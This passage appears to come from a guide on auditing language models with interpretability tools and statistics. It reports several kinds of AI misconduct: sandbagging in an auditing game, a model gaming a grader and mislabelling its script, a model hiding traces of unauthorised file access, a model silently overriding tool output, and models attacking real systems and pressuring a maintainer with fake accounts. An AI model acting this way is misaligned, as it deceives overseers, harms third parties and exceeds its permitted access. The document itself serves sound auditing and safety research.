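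Suppose an auditor hides a cluster of 6,000 descriptions about school assignments and marking. Most concern users' homework, but 30 describe the model as expecting its own answer to be scored by a hidden checker. Hiding the cluster removes all 30. A narrower rule would hide a description only if it refers to marking someone else's work, though it would take more effort to write and apply.

The auditor should also record who suppressed a category, why, and for which version of the model, and let the decision expire when a new version arrives. Software can keep counting the hidden descriptions. If the homework cluster grows from 6,000 descriptions to 20,000 while the number of homework conversations stays the same, someone should reopen it. A small random sample of the hidden items can reveal changes that don't show up in the count.

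## How can auditors avoid cherry-picking and estimate what they missed?

Any ranking or exclusion of descriptions reflects what the auditor already expects to find. A large collection contains support for almost any suspicion, so even an honest auditor can reach a false conclusion by selecting from it.

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model hides its knowledge of chemistry, and reads the descriptions of the 100 features most active on chemistry questions. Descriptions about hedging, mistakes, refusal, pretence or missing information would seem to fit. If each unrelated description has a 2% chance of seeming to fit, there is about an 87% chance that at least one in 100 unrelated descriptions will. The auditor may then quote that one and leave out the other 99 without noticing they made a choice. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) raises a similar concern about interpretability research,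 where many findings rest on a few examples or on qualitative judgement.

### Testing thousands of features at once

An auditor can use a statistical test, rather than impressions, to compare each feature's activity on suspicious and ordinary transcripts. The test gives a p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the feature had no connection with the suspicion. Researchers often count a p-value below 0.05 as a hit. If an auditor tests 50,000 unrelated features at that level, about 2,500 (50,000 × 0.05) will be hits by chance. Among the descriptions of those 2,500 features, the auditor will probably find a dozen that seem to support the suspicion.

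The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives one in a million. This keeps the chance of even one false hit below 5%, but it also discards many weaker effects that are real. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of hits that are false. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) describes it as much less conservative and widely used in exploratory work. It has four steps:

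1. Choose the share of false hits to accept on average, *q*.
2. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest rank *k* whose p-value is no higher than *k* × *q* ÷ *m*.
4. Count every feature from rank 1 to rank *k* as a hit.

The table applies these steps to ten invented p-values with *q* = 0.05.

| Rank *k* | p-value | Limit, *k* × 0.05 ÷ 10 | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
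| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 | No |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 | 0.048 | 0.035 | No |
| 8 | 0.200 | 0.040 | No |
| 9 | 0.450 | 0.045 | No |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.050 | No |

The fifth feature is the last whose p-value is within its limit, so the first five features are hits, including the fourth, whose p-value exceeds its own limit. Without any correction there would be seven hits, and with Bonferroni there would be two. The limit is based on how many hits chance alone would produce. If none of the ten features mattered, about 10 × 0.024 = 0.24 of them would have p-values of 0.024 or less. The auditor has five, so chance accounts for roughly 0.24 ÷ 5, or about 5%, of the hits.

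The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or if they are positively related in certain ways. SAE features may meet neither condition, since related features often rise and fall together, and absorption can stop one feature from firing when another does. A stricter version, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, works under any dependence. It divides *q* by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*, which is about 2.9 for ten tests and 11.4 for 50,000. Under this procedure, only the first feature in the table would remain a hit.

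Dependence between features also makes the number of false hits vary more from audit to audit. If 200 features are nearly identical, a coincidence that makes one of them a false hit will probably make all 200 false hits. The false discovery rate is an average across audits, so an auditor could meet a 5% target with no false hits in 19 audits and only false hits in the twentieth.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tested a method for correlated features that creates an artificial copy of each feature, called a knockoff. The knockoff has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the property under study. A classifier then receives both sets, and a feature counts as a hit only if the classifier relies on it much more than on its knockoff. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 of the 512 most active features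 in one layer of a small model as related to the sentiment of film reviews.

Enkhbayar suggests reporting that at most 10% of the 129 are false, but this rate too is only an average. The guarantee also depends on the copies being realistic, but Enkhbayar drew them from a bell-shaped distribution, and SAE features are often exactly zero. The result doesn't show that the other 383 features are noise, since some may have missed the threshold because there was too little data.

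A feature that passes any of these tests is associated with a behaviour but may not affect it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, used Benjamini–Hochberg to select features on 7,063 prompts and measured their effects on another 1,755. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", switching off the feature ranked first for that task barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they chose this example after the main analysis, and give their selection rule.

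### Suggestive features in the sandbagging game

A December 2025 experiment shows how easily descriptions can seem to confirm a known answer. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to work out which ones underperformed on purpose.

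| Model | What the red team did | Sandbagging? |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Trained it to imitate a weaker model on many tasks unless given a password | Yes |
| Oak | Trained it to underperform only on hacking exercises | Yes |
| Baobab | Trained it to overuse double negatives | No |
| Maple | Trained it to switch languages while reasoning | No |
| Yew | Padded a small model with layers that do nothing | No |

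The blue team didn't know any of this. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes (simple classifiers trained on activations), it had classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three innocent models and cleared Cedar. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

Many of the mistakes came from reading ordinary behaviour as evidence of sandbagging. Yew was a disguised copy of the small model the blue team used as its trusted reference. Because Yew looked larger, the team expected more from it. Its failures therefore seemed deliberate, and the team put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%, though the scoring rules encouraged extreme figures and the team may have been less certain than this suggests. An automated agent that read Baobab's transcripts noted that the model's accuracy of 49.9% was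 almost exactly half, and suggested that Baobab had chosen this score to avoid suspicion. The agent could probably have interpreted 40% or 60% as suspicious just as easily.

The blue team did not use SAEs. After the game, when everyone knew the answers, the researchers examined Cedar and Oak with Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, the model both were derived from. They recorded the ten most active features on each of 100 ordinary requests. In Cedar, a feature described as "The assistant is explaining a programming error and its solution" was in the top ten for all 100 requests. In Oak, a feature about rejecting the user's request was in the top ten for 60, although the requests were harmless. Features like these were less prominent in the original Llama model.

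An auditor looking for sandbagging could easily build a case from those two descriptions, and would probably ignore the description of Cedar's second most frequent feature, which came from the same list. That feature was in the top ten for 81 of the 100 requests and was described as covering Indonesian and Malay grammatical particles.

The researchers also looked specifically at features about hedging, mistakes, failure and refusal. One of them, feature 17006, was described as "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information". It was more active when Cedar took the tests than on ordinary requests, and this rise was larger than in the original model or in Cedar with its password. However, the contrast appeared only after the researchers adjusted for the feature's unusually low activity in Cedar on ordinary requests. Its activity also corresponded only weakly to how much Cedar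 sandbagged on each test. In Oak, the feature's activity did not differ significantly between the locked and unlocked versions.

The original model wasn't sandbagging and hadn't explicitly refused anything, but its most active feature on the tests concerned explaining why the assistant can't fulfil an unethical request. Taylor and colleagues note that a blue team could have taken this as a sign of sandbagging. They couldn't measure how often such mistakes would happen, because the three innocent models came from other base models and had no comparable SAEs. They remained "largely divided" on how much SAEs would have helped. The descriptions might have justified a closer look at Cedar and Oak, but there is no evidence that they would have distinguished the guilty models from the innocent ones.

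### Controls with nothing to find

Auditors can test a method by running it where there is nothing to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia, a family of open language models, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the models' learned weights with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and had Llama 3.1 70B describe and score 100 features from each SAE. In many settings, especially with larger models, the fuzzing scores were close to those for the trained models. Scores fell to near chance only in a stricter control that replaced each occurrence of a word with new random noise.

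The descriptions of the random models' features may still have been correct. A random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a feature that fires on "return", and a description can correctly mention that word. But that description would only give information about the text, not about what the model had learned.

Other evidence suggests that SAEs do find more in trained models than in random ones. The features of the random models tended to fire on one word or a few, while those of the trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers. An earlier study of one-layer models found that description scores did separate trained from random networks, and a study of chess models found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from the trained ones. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may well capture real features of trained models,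 but that a high average score doesn't prove it. An auditor who wants to rely on a particular feature can at least check whether it responds to more than one word.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and fixed parts of the SAE at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. On a test of editing the model's knowledge, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained SAEs scored 0.72. The rest of each SAE could still learn from a trained model's activations, so its features weren't meaningless. But the result undermines the idea that good scores show an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

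Shuffling the descriptions is a control that takes less work. A description that explains a feature should predict its activations much better than one borrowed from another feature. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) used passages cut at random points and reports an average correlation of 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

Chen also found that some fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia contained an unintended clue. The passages that didn't activate a feature had more marked words, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in those that did. A rule that only counted the marked words, and was given the number in the inactive passages, achieved an accuracy of 0.969, averaged over active and inactive passages. The language models that read the descriptions achieved 0.838. Those models showed no sign of using the clue, and removing it did not change the score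 of the one Chen retested. But a test with such a clue can't show whether a high score comes from the description.

### The dead salmon argument

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people and asking it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found apparent brain responses because it didn't correct for the thousands of locations tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on AI models has the same weakness and should test its findings against random alternatives.

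Its demonstration uses BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Across 300 film-review sentences, some measurements of the model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05). Correcting for multiple comparisons would probably make these correlations statistically insignificant, but a classifier trained on the random model's activations could still predict sentiment better than chance, because the activations contain information about the words.

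The proposed remedy is to compare the trained model with many randomised copies. If *B* is the number of copies and *r* is how many of them score at least as well as the trained model, then:

p-value = (1 + *r*) ÷ (*B* + 1)

No layer of trained BERT predicted sentiment significantly better than 100 random copies of the model, although every layer did better than guessing. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random copies. In a small Pythia model, the final layers represented the locations of places significantly better than versions with random layers did.

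A layer can fail this test and still contain the information, because the words themselves may already supply it, leaving little for the trained layers to add. An auditor who wants to know whether a model represents a user's nationality may not care whether training put that information there. For an auditor worried about a recent change, the model from just before the change is usually a better control than a random network.

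*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* responds to the objection that better methods will solve the problem by arguing that many of the improvements so far are themselves statistical controls. It also argues that people who care only about whether a finding is useful still need a baseline to test that. It does not ask for these tests in exploratory work, where the aim is to generate hypotheses.

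The test can also take little compute. Shuffling labels or randomising part of a model requires no retraining, and 20 random copies are enough for a p-value as low as 1 ÷ 21, or 0.048. That is adequate for one claim but not for a search through a dictionary. To find 100 hits among 50,000 features with Benjamini–Hochberg at 5%, an auditor needs p-values of about 0.0001, which require about 10,000 random copies. Using the copies to test a single summary figure, such as the number of features that pass, is more practical. Controls that need a new SAE take more compute. Each SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours on one A100 processor.

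Some false explanations pass all of these checks. Suppose two units in a model both copy the input, and the output switches on if either unit is on. One auditor could show that the first unit is enough to produce the behaviour, and another could show the same for the second. Each explanation would be well tested but leave out half the mechanism. Forcing the omitted unit on while the input is off would expose the mistake, but an auditor who is satisfied with the explanation they already have may never try it.

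### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest safeguard is to write down the hypothesis before looking at the test data. The record should name the pattern, the transcripts, the measure and the result that would count as failure. A hypothesis might be, "Descriptions will mention a hidden grader in at least three times as many transcripts from the new model as from the old one." *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) points out that researchers who fix a numerical target in advance can't quietly switch to a weaker claim if they miss it.

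Chen's study, for example, lists the decision rules fixed in advance, the outcome of each, the departures from the plan, and the analyses the plan didn't include. Several outcomes are listed as "not shown". Writing such a plan may take a few hours, and the harder part is having to report the failures. A plan can't cover surprises, so an auditor who notices something unexpected should label it as exploratory and test it on new data.

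To avoid cherry-picking and estimate what they missed, auditors need to keep some transcripts unread. Chen tried three simple rules for beating the fuzzing test without knowing how many marks the inactive passages carried. On the first set of features, the rules scored 0.905, 0.173 and 0.924. The best of several rules may score well by luck, so Chen left the two good ones unchanged and applied them to 500 new features. They scored 0.902 and 0.913, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On a small set of runs from another model, however, neither rule was clearly better than the language models.

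An auditor should split the data by conversation rather than by description, and keep transcripts built from the same template together. Setting data aside makes the auditor more likely to miss rare behaviours. If a behaviour occurs in one transcript in 1,000, an auditor who reads 1,000 transcripts has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. If half of them are set aside, the chance falls to 39%.

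Blinding means the auditor doesn't know which model is the suspect and which is the control. A colleague can remove the names and shuffle the files, though the auditor may still recognize the models by their writing styles. A single pair of models is a poor test, because a guess is right half the time. With five independent pairs, an auditor who guessed would get all five right only about 3% of the time.

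In the sandbagging game, blinding didn't stop the blue team from inventing suspicious readings of innocent behaviour, but it let the researchers count those errors. It also took a lot of work. The researchers had to build five models, keep two teams apart and appoint a referee, and the blue team alone had 240 hours. The innocent models also needed oddities of their own. In an earlier trial without those oddities, the blue team made no false accusations, which would have made its methods look far better than they were.

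The easiest safeguard is to give a denominator with every example. The blue team found a transcript in which Maple, playing noughts and crosses, became a character called Stein who threatened to escape from a "virtual dungeon" and hunt down his captor. On its own, this would alarm any reader, but Taylor and colleagues report that it was one of 3,200 transcripts of that game, or about 0.03%. The count shows that the behaviour was rare in that setting. It doesn't show that the behaviour was harmless, and they acknowledge that Maple may not deserve the label "benign". For a feature, an auditor can likewise report how many descriptions they read before choosing the one they present, provided they kept count.

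### Sampling the discard pile

These safeguards reduce false findings but don't show what the auditor overlooked. Lawyers face a similar problem when they must hand over every document relevant to a lawsuit. In technology-assisted review, software ranks the documents and people read those most likely to be relevant. To estimate how many they missed, reviewers can count the relevant documents in a random sample of the unread ones. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) calls the share of unread documents that are relevant "elusion".

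An auditor who finds nothing in a random sample may still have missed many items. If the true rate of hits is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* randomly chosen items is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3 ÷ *n*, known as the rule of three. After 300 items with no hits, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. Among a million descriptions, there could still be about 10,000 misses.

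The table assumes that the auditor has already found 120 relevant descriptions and then finds none in a sample from a million discarded ones.

| Items sampled | Highest likely rate | Possible misses | Lowest likely recall | Reading time at 10 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 1% | 50 minutes |
| 2,399 | 0.125% | 1,250 | 9% | 7 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 55% | 83 hours |

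According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), the middle row's sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, and this led to "an odd fixation" on the number among legal reviewers. In a collection of a million, two percentage points is 20,000 documents, so the sample size suits cases where relevant documents are fairly common, and dangerous behaviour in a model may be much rarer.

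The auditor can find misses with a smaller sample by sampling most heavily where they are likely, such as just below a search's cut-off or in a suppressed category. Suppose a search excludes 999,000 descriptions, 80 of which are relevant, and 60 of those 80 are among the 20,000 ranked just below the cut-off. The auditor would need to sample about 37,000 of the 999,000 at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one relevant description, but only about 1,000 of the 20,000. To estimate the total number missed, the auditor would still need a separate sample from the rest.

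The rule of three also assumes that the reader recognises every hit and that the sampled items are independent, so it is better to take one description from each of 300 transcripts than 100 from each of three. The auditor should read the full transcript for some of the sample, in case the descriptions omit the problem. The model writing the descriptions might also mislead its readers, so part of the check should use evidence the model did not produce.

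### When to stop reading

Reviewers commonly stop after 50 or 200 irrelevant documents in a row. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) reports that this often leaves many relevant documents unread or saves little work. If 1% of the remaining documents are relevant and their order is random, there is a 61% chance that the next 50 are all irrelevant and a 13% chance that the next 200 are.

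Other rules have their own problems:

- Reading a fixed number of items makes the cost predictable, but takes no account of what the auditor finds.
- Stopping after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for every relevant one found allows more reading when there is more to find. With 120 relevant descriptions, the auditor would stop at 2,543, which may be far too early for a rare problem in a collection of a million.
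- Estimating the total number of relevant items from an initial random sample gives a target to aim for. If the estimate is slightly too high, however, the auditor may have to read everything in search of items that don't exist.

Auditors also cherry-pick if they estimate recall repeatedly and stop as soon as an estimate passes a target such as 80%. Random error will sometimes push an estimate above 80% when the true recall is 70%, and each new estimate is another chance for this to happen. The estimates are also very crude for rare problems. If 200 of a million descriptions are relevant, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about two of them, so the estimated recall will often be 0%, 50% or 100%.

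Auditors can also estimate what they missed by running two independent searches. If one finds 40 relevant descriptions, the other finds 30, and 20 appear in both, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60. Together the searches found 50, which suggests that they missed about ten. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If both searches tend to miss the same descriptions, as searches by two language models often will, their results overlap more than independent searches would, and the estimate of what they missed is too low.

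An audit plan is easier to defend if the auditor decides before starting how much to read, how many discarded descriptions to sample at the end, and what to do if that sample contains a hit. One description of a harmless quirk might only go into the report, while one that suggests sabotage should reopen the search. The auditor then needs a new random sample to check the result, because the old one influenced where they looked.

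## What turns a pattern into a finding someone can act on?

When the reading stops, an auditor has a short list of patterns. "Descriptions mention Russian before the model answers in Russian" is one, but it doesn't tell anyone what to repair. Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, argues that interpretability methods rarely connect understanding to action, and proposes systems that generate explicit hypotheses about a model's internals and test them. An auditor can do the same in five steps:

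1. Read the transcripts behind the descriptions in full, in case the text itself explains the pattern.
2. State a claim that could turn out to be false, and decide what result would count against it.
3. Test the claim with a method that doesn't share the descriptions' errors.
4. Measure how often the behaviour happens, and out of how many cases.
5. Name the decision that depends on the answer, such as whether to correct a dataset or delay a release.

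The third step is a matter of degree, because some methods share more with an NLA description than others do.

| Check | What it shares with the description | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the same activation again | The verbalizer and all its habits | Whether the wording is stable |
| Jacobian lens or SAE features | The activation | Whether another tool finds the same concept |
| Attribution graph | The model's internals, but not the verbalizer | Which internal units contributed to an answer |
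| Rerunning with a changed prompt | Nothing | Whether behaviour depends on the changed detail |
| Searching the training data | Nothing | Whether the suspected cause exists |

### Language switching, step by step

In the transcript where Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the prompt's mention of vodka was an obvious explanation. Reading the transcript from the start made that explanation less convincing, because the descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian.

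The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the user's "real" first language being Russian. Almost no evidence could have disproved a claim that the model was preoccupied with Russian. The researchers suspected a more specific cause, which was that finetuning examples had been only half translated. A model trained on translated prompts with untranslated responses could learn to guess the user's first language from slight cues and answer in it.

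Two checks could have undermined this claim, but both supported it. The count of language references across the five transcripts (Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish) ruled out the possibility that the descriptions mentioned foreign languages at random. A search of the training data found examples of the suspected kind.

The data search is better evidence than the count, because the count relies on the same NLA that suggested the idea. Even so, the examples could be in the data without causing the switching. A stronger test would be to repeat the training without them and see whether the switching stops.

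Frequency is the weakest part of the case. All five transcripts contained a switch, so they can't show how often descriptions point to a foreign language when no switch follows. If that happened in 195 of 10,000 transcripts, and the descriptions correctly signaled a switch in another 5, 97.5% of alarms based on them would be false.

Correcting the data was still an easy decision with little risk, because a translated prompt with an untranslated response is a mistake whether or not it caused the switching. An auditor who wanted to discard weeks of training would need stronger evidence of the cause.

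### The misreported tool result

In automated tests, Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's output when the result was inaccurate or surprising. In one case, a rigged tool returned 492 and the model reported 491 without comment. The system prompt described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, but it also instructed the model to report results accurately.

One possible claim is that the model had already computed 491 and relied on its own answer. A much more serious claim is that it planned to deceive the user about the tool.

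Attribution graphs supported the claim about the earlier calculation. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active across the original problem, before the tool ran, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. The model used both when it answered, but relied more on its own result. This evidence depends on the features' labels but not on the verbalizer. It explains which number the model gave, but not why it left out the conflict.

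The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. This is evidence against planned deceit, because a plan should have left signs earlier. But NLA descriptions can miss things, as they did on the blackmail evaluation, so they may have missed earlier signs here too.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes what appears to be a similar case from the audit of Opus 4.6, in which the model silently replaced a tool's incorrect output with the correct value. The Jacobian lens showed "hiding" when the model called the tool, before the wrong output came back, so the model couldn't have been planning to conceal the error. The paper attributes the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private.

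The lens also showed "secret" immediately after the wrong output appeared. This is harder to interpret because it could reflect the same instruction or an intention to say nothing. An auditor could remove the privacy wording and run the task again. If the model disclosed the conflict, the instruction would be the more likely reason for its earlier silence. If it stayed silent and "secret" still appeared, the auditor would have more reason to suspect concealment.

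The evidence so far supports the modest finding that the model overrode the tool with an answer it had already calculated and didn't disclose this. A developer could respond by training the model to report such conflicts. To decide how urgent that is, they would need to know how often the model overrides a tool without saying so when the tool is wrong.

### A grader that nobody mentioned

In the Claude Mythos Preview case, which Anthropic published in the model's system card, part of the claim can be checked without interpretability. Anyone can read the script and see both the forbidden macro and the variable indicating that it wasn't used. The NLA descriptions add only the motive of misleading a grader.

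That motive has not been proved. The model might have copied the instruction into the script as a label and then failed to follow it. The verbalizer might also have inferred a trick from the false label, as a human reader would. The evidence also doesn't show that the model would have behaved differently if it had expected no grading. To test this, an auditor could run the task several hundred times, tell the model in half of the runs that nobody will score the script, and compare how often the false label appears in each half.

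Other evidence from the same model's training makes the grader explanation more plausible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February staff noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that had never mentioned one. They concluded that it had picked up the habit from training tasks whose prompts included a reviewer. They went back to a checkpoint from before the habit appeared, losing three days of training, and changed the tasks. Because the notes were visible in the model's outputs, staff could act without first settling what the model was thinking.

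*Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, describes another case. Mythos Preview inserted code that gave it permission to edit a file it shouldn't have had access to, then removed the traces and described this as tidying up. Internal representations of concealment were active at the time, and an NLA description called the action "cleanup to avoid detection". The agreement between the two tools makes it less likely that the verbalizer invented the concept. But both tools read the internals of a model that was covering its tracks, and a model might also represent concealment while reading about someone else covering theirs. Anthropic described such cover-ups as extremely rare.

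### What steering can confirm

An NLA's reconstructor makes it possible to steer a model by editing a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the couplet about the carrot, using the activation at the end of the first line:

1. They took the description, which suggested that the next line would end in "rabbit", and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
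2. The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into two activations.
3. They added the difference between the two, Δ, to the model's real activation *h* at that token.

The steered activation was:

*h* + *α* × ‖*h*‖ × Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

The strength *α* sets the size of the change relative to the activation itself, so 0.5 means a change half as long as *h*.

At steering strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

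The experiment confirms that the direction produced from the edited description changes the rhyme as predicted. It is weaker evidence that the model had planned to write "rabbit", because a large push towards "mouse" might put that word into almost any sentence. The researchers acknowledge this problem.

They avoid it in an experiment where the prompt requests an odd number but a formula rewards even ones. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward, and steered the model at a single token of the prompt. The model gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random direction, and it always gave a number. The edit contained no instruction to choose odd numbers, so the result suggests that the direction affected how the model represented the reward, which in turn affected its choice. But the experiment used Opus 4.6 on an artificial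 task, so it can't confirm what Mythos Preview was doing with its macro.

A failed steering test doesn't show that a description is wrong. When the researchers replaced the activation outright with the one reconstructed from the "mouse" description, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. Claude Haiku 3.5 consistently did when they used an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located its planning. The Opus test may therefore have used the wrong layer, but the plan might also have been spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction might have been too inaccurate.

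### Removing the suspicion of a test

Auditors can also remove a concept and see what changes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports such a test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenario. While the model was still reading the emails, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers chose 28 words and word fragments that clearly referred to an artificial situation and removed their directions from the model's activations. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the removal.

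| | Unchanged model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Said in its reasoning that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 (7%) |

This is much stronger than a description that mentions a test, because it links the representation to a change in behaviour and reports the number of runs. The model still refused in 93% of the altered runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Removing 28 directions may instead have damaged the model's judgement in general, and removing 28 unrelated directions would test this. In practice, a developer can't conclude from zero attempts in 180 runs that the model wouldn't attempt blackmail if it believed the situation was real.

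The same paper tested the lens on two models that researchers had deliberately trained to have faults. One was trained to exploit supposed biases in its reward model. "Reward" or "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of this model's responses, even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never for a comparison model without the fault.

The other model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" when the researchers made the response begin with "I". These words were already common after the model had trained on documents about cheating, before it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. An auditor therefore could not tell from the words alone whether the model had learned to cheat. The paper suggests using the lens for screening. An auditor would still need a behavioural test to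 find out what the model does.

### How incident investigations used this evidence

The most detailed public example is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In four incidents, Claude models working on hacking exercises gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. In July, Anthropic reported that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed everything was simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based solely on what Claude said it believed.

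In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its reasoning, and Anthropic used several methods to check whether this reflected its internal state. One was the template lens, which compares an activation with the average activation that precedes a given word.

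| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| NLA descriptions | Of 234 actions whose reasoning called the environment simulated, 44 (19%) had descriptions suggesting it was real |
| Template lens | Words of doubt registered at 11.6% of tokens in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control |
| Showing each tool output to a separate copy of the model | The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems, but the original reasoning clearly did so for only about 1% of actions |
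| Rerunning from just before the model committed to the upload, with stronger signs of reality | The model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but acted outside the exercise about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
| Rerunning with an explicit statement that the system was real | The model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so |

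Anthropic calls the results from the two interpretability tools inconclusive on their own. It counted descriptions only where the nearby text didn't mention or question reality, which removes one source of error. But the systems were real, so the descriptions might reflect realistic details in the tool outputs rather than doubt. Running the same count on a simulated exercise would show how often such descriptions appear by mistake.

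Anthropic also looked for signs of rationalisation when it interrupted Mythos 5 to ask about its situation. It counted an answer only if at least ten tokens showed such signs in at least three of five repeated sets of descriptions. Of the 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless and the environment simulated, 103 (4%) met this standard. But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" might only summarise the text.

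For another of the models, the investigators added a comparison. They found the signal in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack real targets but carried on anyway, and no reliable signal in answers in which it accepted that the targets were real and stopped. The value of this comparison depends on how often the model stopped for this reason. If it did so in only 15 answers, for example, a signal with the same 5% frequency would be absent from all of them nearly half the time.

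Anthropic trusts the models' written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. The reruns are more useful for deciding what to change, because they show that Mythos 5 continued despite hints that the situation was real but mostly stopped when told so explicitly. One of Anthropic's own monitors, which read the written reasoning, would have missed this incident because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

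Anthropic's account of the Claude Opus 4.7 incident doesn't use activation descriptions. The model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. In unchanged reruns, it engaged with the company's systems about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record showing the company was real left the rate at about 67%. A notice forbidding access lowered it to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator lowered it to zero. This points to a clear remedy, which is to tell the model what it may and may not access. Anthropic had already begun asking outside testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access.

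In a separate incident in July 2026, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%). With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

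AISI's researchers based their conclusions on behaviour, written reasoning and direct questions. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model calls the situation simulated in its reasoning, which evaluators can do without knowing what the model believed.

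### Writing the finding down

A finding can still fail after it reaches the people who could act on it. Anthropic acknowledges that human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, which left the tasks in use for longer. A written finding should therefore include the most likely rival explanation and a way to test it, so that a reader who doubts the claim has something to check before dismissing it. The language-switching case could be written up like this:

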